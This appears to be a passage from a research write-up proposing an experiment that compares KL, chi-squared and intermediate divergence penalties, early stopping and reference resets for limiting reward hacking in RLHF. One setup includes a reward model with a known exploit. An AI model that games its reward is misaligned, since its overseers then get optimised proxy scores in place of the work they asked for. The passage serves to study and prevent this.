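A decisive experiment would train one language model against one proxy, using KL, χ² and an intermediate divergence as separate penalties. Each penalty would need perhaps eight coefficients, ranging from too strict to clearly too weak, and several random seeds. The researchers would use the same small set of true-reward labels to choose each method's coefficient and stopping point, then compare the chosen models on new prompts. The experiment would also include early stopping and reference resets as alternatives, since resets gave higher true reward than a lower β in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

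The test should use an ordinary reward model and one with a known rare exploit, and mix prompts where the reward model is reliable with prompts where it isn't. The theory predicts that χ² has the greatest advantage on such a mixture. If a tuned KL penalty does equally well there, the advantage in earlier experiments probably came from stricter regularization. If χ² does better, even when the models are compared at equal proxy reward, the shape of the penalty matters.

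The researchers should also report how far each coefficient can be from its best value before true reward falls below the reference policy's. A developer who can't measure true reward may care more about that margin than about which method has the higher peak true reward.
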